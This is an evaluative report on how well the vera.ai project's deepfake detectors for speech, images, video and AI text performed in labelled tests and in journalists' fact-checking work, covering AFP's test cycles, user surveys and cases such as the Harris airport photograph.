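Vera.ai's speech detector, from Fraunhofer IDMT, did worse than vera.ai's best image detectors. It gives each segment a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the detected traces are in synthetic speech than in natural speech. It clearly detected a fake recording in which French president Emmanuel Macron announced his resignation, with a median score of 11.7.

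In late 2024 AFP tried the first version on ten recordings that earlier fact-checks had exposed as synthetic. The detector recognised four fully and two in part, and missed the other four. It also produced many false positives on 11 recordings of real voices. AFP had relied on other detection software to establish that the ten fakes were synthetic, so the sample may have included too many fakes that software can recognise. If so, the detector would probably do even worse on other fakes.

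The second version, which AFP tested in early 2025, detected only 4 of 17 synthetic recordings, most of them only in part, and wrongly flagged 4 of 10 real voices. The samples are small, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 7% to 50%. Even 50% would be poor for a tool that also flags so many real voices.

The detector had done much better on laboratory benchmarks such as ASVspoof, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech. Teyssou and colleagues attribute some of the gap to problems with the training material, which the developers have since fixed, and some to benchmarks that don't sufficiently represent real attackers' methods. Developers rarely know how a fake found online was made, so they struggle to work out why a detector missed it.

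AASIST, an open-source speech detector, shows the same gap, with an almost perfect AUC on ASVspoof data but only 0.43 on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Chandra and colleagues found that even detectors they had retrained on the dataset were 18% less accurate when a recording had background music, which people often add to deepfakes. The best commercial speech detector reached 89% accuracy, but this figure is probably too high, because when the labellers couldn't trace a suspicious recording to a source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake.

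Speech detectors can still do well under more controlled conditions. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller (2026) asked 1,768 people to judge samples of real speech and fake speech from 138 systems. The listeners recognised 71% of the fakes and 64% of the real samples, while a detector used for comparison stayed above 94.5% accuracy in every condition. This is weak evidence of how well the Fraunhofer detector would handle a compressed clip from Facebook.

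AFP concluded that the Fraunhofer detector was not yet ready for release to users. This probably explains why the EBU's September 2025 list includes speech detection for Truly Media but not for the Plugin.

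## How the detectors fare in journalists' daily work

Vera.ai's partners also studied how people used the tools, because counting a detector's mistakes on labelled files doesn't show whether journalists understand its scores or what happens when they publish them.

### Test cycles and group sessions

AFP ran six test cycles between October 2023 and July 2025, each lasting five to nine weeks. Testers tried new features of the Verification Plugin on real cases while AFP's team observed them, discussed problems with them and read the server logs. Teyssou and colleagues count 490 testers, 59% of them in Europe. AFP's team also stepped in more than 100 times over the whole project to help users finish a verification. This probably taught the developers a lot, but some testers had much better support than an ordinary user would.

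Deutsche Welle and the EBU held separate group sessions with 52 people, many of them from European public broadcasters. Participants usually tried a prototype for about two weeks, filled in a questionnaire and then discussed the tool with each other and its developers. The groups were small, with seven or eight people in each round on the speech detector.

The partners recruited testers from the Plugin's registered users, respondents to an earlier survey, audiences at EDMO training sessions and fact-checking conferences, and their own professional contacts. People who register for advanced tools or attend workshops on them are probably more skilled at verification than most journalists, and people who tried the Plugin once and gave up had little reason to take part. It is therefore hard to believe that the participants were "fully representative" of the intended users, as Teyssou and colleagues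 claim, and the results probably overstate how well an average journalist would cope. However, experienced testers may find faults that a beginner would miss.

Neither method included a comparison group working without detectors. The cases testers raised can show how errors arise, but not how often they occur.

### What the surveys measured

In AFP's last survey, which opened in late June 2025, 72 Plugin users rated the tools from 1 to 5. Keyframe extraction scored highest, at 4.44. The detector for AI-generated images scored 3.44 (Teyssou and colleagues also give 3.41), and the deepfake video detector scored 3.22. Forty-seven respondents named keyframes as the most useful feature in their daily work. This makes sense because most false videos on social media are real footage in a misleading context.

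These ratings measure satisfaction, not accuracy. Several respondents complained that the Plugin couldn't load certain links, especially from Facebook, which might lead users to give a good detector a low rating. Users might also rate a bad detector highly if they never learned that a score was wrong. The respondents included AFP's own staff.

An earlier survey, in 2024, asked 30 people about the image detector alone. It used UEQ+, a standard questionnaire with a scale from −3 to +3, where 0 is neutral. On average, users found the detector moderately helpful and useful (0.97) but were neutral on whether it was explainable and unambiguous (−0.05). Many had trouble interpreting a coloured bar that AFP had carried over from an older tool for spotting edited photographs.

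AFP replaced the bar with a gauge and added explanations. In the 2025 survey, users rated the AI detectors 3.93 out of 5 for being easy to understand. The new design probably helped, although the two surveys asked different questions on different scales.

### The Harris photograph

In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fabricate a photograph of the crowd waiting for her at Detroit's airport. Journalists on the tarmac had documented the crowd, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump, railing about crowd sizes, falsely claims a photo* (2024). But a US academic initiative set up to detect deepfakes during the campaign flagged the photograph as AI-generated. The mistake caused confusion for 24 hours, until a human verifier reviewed the result and the initiative retracted it.

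One of vera.ai's experimental models made the same mistake on a copy from X. AFP had not released that model, and the public version of the Plugin correctly gave the photograph a low score. The Observers, a fact-checking team at the broadcaster France 24, then cited this score as a clue that the image was unlikely to be AI-generated.

They were right about the photograph, but the score was poor evidence that it was real. AFP designed the Plugin to expose fakes, not to confirm that something is real. The Plugin's main public model, LDM, misses about four fakes in five. At the rates in Viginum's test, someone who thought the photograph equally likely to be real or fake should have been only about 55% confident that it was real after LDM did not flag it.

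Other fact-checkers consulted more detectors. Logically Facts' *No, crowd at U.S. Vice President Kamala Harris rally was not fake* reports that three tools rated the photograph as probably real, while a fourth gave a less certain result. Lead Stories' *Image from Kamala Harris August 8 2024 Detroit rally is not AI-generated* (2024) combined a detector's result with video footage of the crowd. The footage is much stronger evidence because it shows the same event from other cameras, whereas several detectors can share a weakness.

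The error, which a labelled test would have counted as one false positive, lent support to a presidential candidate's false claim. Researchers call the tactic of dismissing authentic material as AI-generated the "liar's dividend", and AFP warns in *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026) that false readings from unreliable detectors contribute to it.

### Deepfake videos

The vera.ai deepfake video detector looks for face swapping and face reenactment. Teyssou and colleagues report no recall or false positive rate for it, so the evidence about its performance comes mainly from individual cases. At a fact-checkers' conference in Seoul in June 2023, a speaker showed it failing on a well-known deepfake of the actor Morgan Freeman. The video used lip-syncing, which changes a person's mouth movements to match new speech, and the developers had not included lip-syncing in the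 training data.

Teyssou and colleagues describe lip-syncing as relatively rare, but a rare technique still matters if users believe the tool covers it. AFP later changed the interface to list the two techniques the detector covers. After retraining, the detector did well on new face swaps found online, including some used in cryptocurrency scams.

In late 2024 AFP and EU DisinfoLab examined false positives and found that the detector sometimes mistook blurred faces in the background for face swaps. This happened with an Associated Press video of a Kremlin ceremony and with footage of a Trump rally, probably because of compression. An experienced fact-checker would probably notice that the flagged face belonged to a bystander, but someone who looked only at the overall result might not. AFP updated the warning in the Plugin, and its evaluators advised using the detector mainly when there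 is reason to suspect a face swap.

The most serious case came in July 2025. A picture and two videos of a Palestinian journalist covered in blood after an attack on a café in Gaza went viral, and some people claimed the scene was staged. The detector flagged both videos as deepfakes, although nobody suspected a face swap. AFP's evaluators strongly advised the agency's fact-checking editor not to use the results as proof.

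This was good advice even apart from the risk of a false positive, because people were arguing about whether the scene was staged, and the detector couldn't show that. Someone can stage a scene with real faces, so a low score would not have refuted the accusation either.

All these cases came before AFP made the current video model its standard, and Teyssou and colleagues don't say whether this model makes the same mistakes. Fact-checkers who want to check a result with another tool have limited options, because few detectors can analyse video, according to The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), which reports the results of tests by the New York Times.

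### Detectors in published fact-checks

Detectors have also helped fact-checkers publish correct results. In early 2024 the Observers used LDM to fact-check a disinformation campaign against protesting Indian farmers, and interviewed AFP's Valentin Porcellini, who develops the Plugin, about the result. LDM is much more useful in a case like this than it was for the Harris photograph. At the rates in Viginum's test, someone who thinks a picture is 50% likely to be fake should raise that estimate to about 91% if LDM flags it.

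In 2025 fact-checkers also began to combine tools. They extracted keyframes from suspicious videos and looked for visible faults, or submitted the frames to Google's SynthID Detector, which searches for an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add. This helped them check a fake video of Israelis apologising for bombing Iran. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Their denials aren't proof, but Google updated the detector after the investigation. Even when the label is correct, it doesn't distinguish an invented scene from a retouched photograph.

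Combining tools can also cause errors. An AFP fact-checker extracted a keyframe from a video of the Princess of Wales and ran it through the image detector. The keyframe tool uses AI to sharpen faces, so the detector could have reacted to the sharpening instead of the original video. The score stayed below the detection threshold, but AFP's evaluators recognised the risk.

Vera.ai's forensic filters, which look for edits to real photographs, had a similar weakness. All three new filters flagged a genuine AFP photograph of the actor Gérard Depardieu as a forgery. Similar pictures without AFP's logo and the photographer's name did not trigger them, so the added lettering was probably the cause.

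According to Teyssou and colleagues, editorial guidelines generally advise journalists against using a detector as their only proof and recommend using it to support inconsistencies already found by other means. In the European Commission's *Arms race over disinformation*, vera.ai's coordinator, Akis Papadopoulos, describes AI4Media's verification tools as a "first line of defence" that flags suspicious material quickly. Screening incoming material requires high recall, while supporting a published verdict requires few false positives. LDM is reasonably good at supporting a verdict, but its low recall would make it a poor choice for screening.

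### What users asked for

Participants in the group sessions wanted to know how a detector had reached its result, how certain the result was and what the model could not do. They also preferred clues they could use in their own investigation over a finished verdict.

In one exercise, ten media professionals and researchers read a Spanish article that the organisers had produced with ChatGPT about an invented ban on almond milk. They were suspicious because they had never heard of the ban, but they couldn't decide whether the text was authentic. The text detector correctly identified it as machine-generated, and a related tool highlighted persuasion techniques, which helped them refine their conclusions. Yet they didn't consider machine generation a key sign of deceit, because some people use AI to write faster. They also complained that the tool showed too much information at once.

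Conflicting information was another problem. When an AFP fact-checker tested text from a Russian website, the detector gave the whole text a score of 0%, meaning that a human had written it, but coloured several sentences as suspicious. The colours came from a separate sentence-level score of about 55%, which the interface didn't display.

Deutsche Welle and the EBU turned such findings into 16 design principles for trustworthy tools. For example, a tool should state its error rates, offer both simple and detailed explanations, let users cross-check results and support users' expertise instead of replacing it. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), a separate study of automated fact-checking tools, found that fact-checkers need explanations that trace a model's reasoning, point to specific evidence and show where information is missing. The study offers independent support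 for the principles, although it did not focus on synthetic media.

The principles are less helpful where they conflict. Tools should be quick to use, but they should also teach users how they work and show the same information in more than one way. The almond-milk group had already found that extra detail could become a burden.

A clear interface can also make people trust a detector more than it deserves. DW Innovation calls trust "an essential prerequisite for adoption". In June 2024, participants in the first session on the speech detector said that short explanations helped them trust the output, but they were looking at an interface prototype, and the partners did not yet have a working model to test. A year later, a group tried a working version on real recordings and had mixed opinions on whether to trust it. The second reaction is more informative, and the doubts were justified because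 the detector did badly in AFP's tests.

### One score or many

The evaluators disagreed about how to present the speech detector's results. Participants in the group sessions favoured a separate score for each short segment of a recording, which shows where to listen more closely without suggesting a definite answer about the whole file. They also liked the absence of red and green. Green could suggest that a recording is safe to use, even though real speech can still contain false information, and some colour-blind people can't tell the two colours apart.

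AFP's evaluators wanted one overall score and traffic-light colours. They argued that many segments in many colours made the result harder to interpret, especially for long recordings that required horizontal scrolling. One user told them that a global score "is the first thing you look at".

The difference is smaller than it sounds, because AFP's proposed design also included a chart of the scores over time. The main risk is that users will read only the overall score, for which AFP suggested using the average or the median. If a one-minute recording contained ten seconds of cloned speech, only five of its 30 two-second segments would be synthetic, so the median would indicate natural speech even if the detector judged every segment correctly. A warning such as "5 of 30 segments look synthetic" would avoid this problem and be quick to read. Participants in the second session suggested something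 similar, a graph showing how many segments were likely to be synthetic.

They also disagreed about error rates. One of the 16 principles is that tools should be open about their false positive rates, but AFP advised the developers not to display a theoretical rate because it made users reluctant to rely on the tool. AFP had good reason to distrust that rate, since the detector produced far more false positives on real recordings than the developers' figure implied. But the developers should replace it with a measured rate. The detector wrongly flagged four of ten real voices in AFP's second test, so users should be reluctant to rely on it.

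None of the evaluators tested which design led to fewer wrong conclusions, so the disagreement rests mostly on what users said they preferred.

### Evidence from outside vera.ai

The human rights group WITNESS has studied detectors in a wider range of countries. In March 2023 it launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects fact-checkers and journalists with forensic experts who analyse suspicious media. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) draws on this work to propose six criteria for judging detectors: performance in real conditions, clear explanations, accessibility, fairness, regular updates and use alongside other verification methods. TRIED is a checklist that doesn't score or rank tools, although the paper calls it a benchmark.

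Their cases agree with the labelled tests in several ways. A video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was too poor in quality for detectors to be of use. In Mexico, journalists ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors and got conflicting results; one detector classified the original as manipulated. The Force's experts also caught a false positive from their own detector on a recording of Ghana's president.

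The cases also reveal problems that AFP's overall error rates can't show. Detectors failed on a recording of a radio conversation from Sudan's civil war because such audio differs from the speech in their training data. In another Sudanese case, the tool could not process the local language. Experts also noted that popular deepfake detectors are trained largely on white faces and were more likely to label videos of other people as fake. A detector with a low average error rate could still be unreliable for a particular newsroom. The cases don't show how common these failures are, because people presumably turn to the Force when a file is hard to judge.

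WITNESS's work also suggests that the rule against using a detector as the only proof can be hard to follow. As anlen and Wojciak point out, fact-checkers often have little else to go on when a phone call is fabricated, because a reverse search won't help. They may therefore depend most on detectors for speech, but vera.ai's speech detector performed poorly, and worse than its other tools.

In early 2026, Tommaso Canetta, who coordinates EDMO's fact-checking, told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that AI tools are necessary but that "currently these tools are not always reliable". He didn't name particular detectors or say how often they fail.

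IDMO, EDMO's Italian hub, summarised tests by the company NewsGuard in its *Audit*. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), which reports the tests, found that five detectors wrongly labelled authentic images as AI-generated 13% of the time overall, and that one did so 40% of the time. According to PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*, the sample was only 15 news photographs of the US–Iran conflict, so these rates correspond to ten errors in 75 checks, six of them by a single tool. That is too few to rank the detectors, but fact-checkers receive this sort of photograph during a war.
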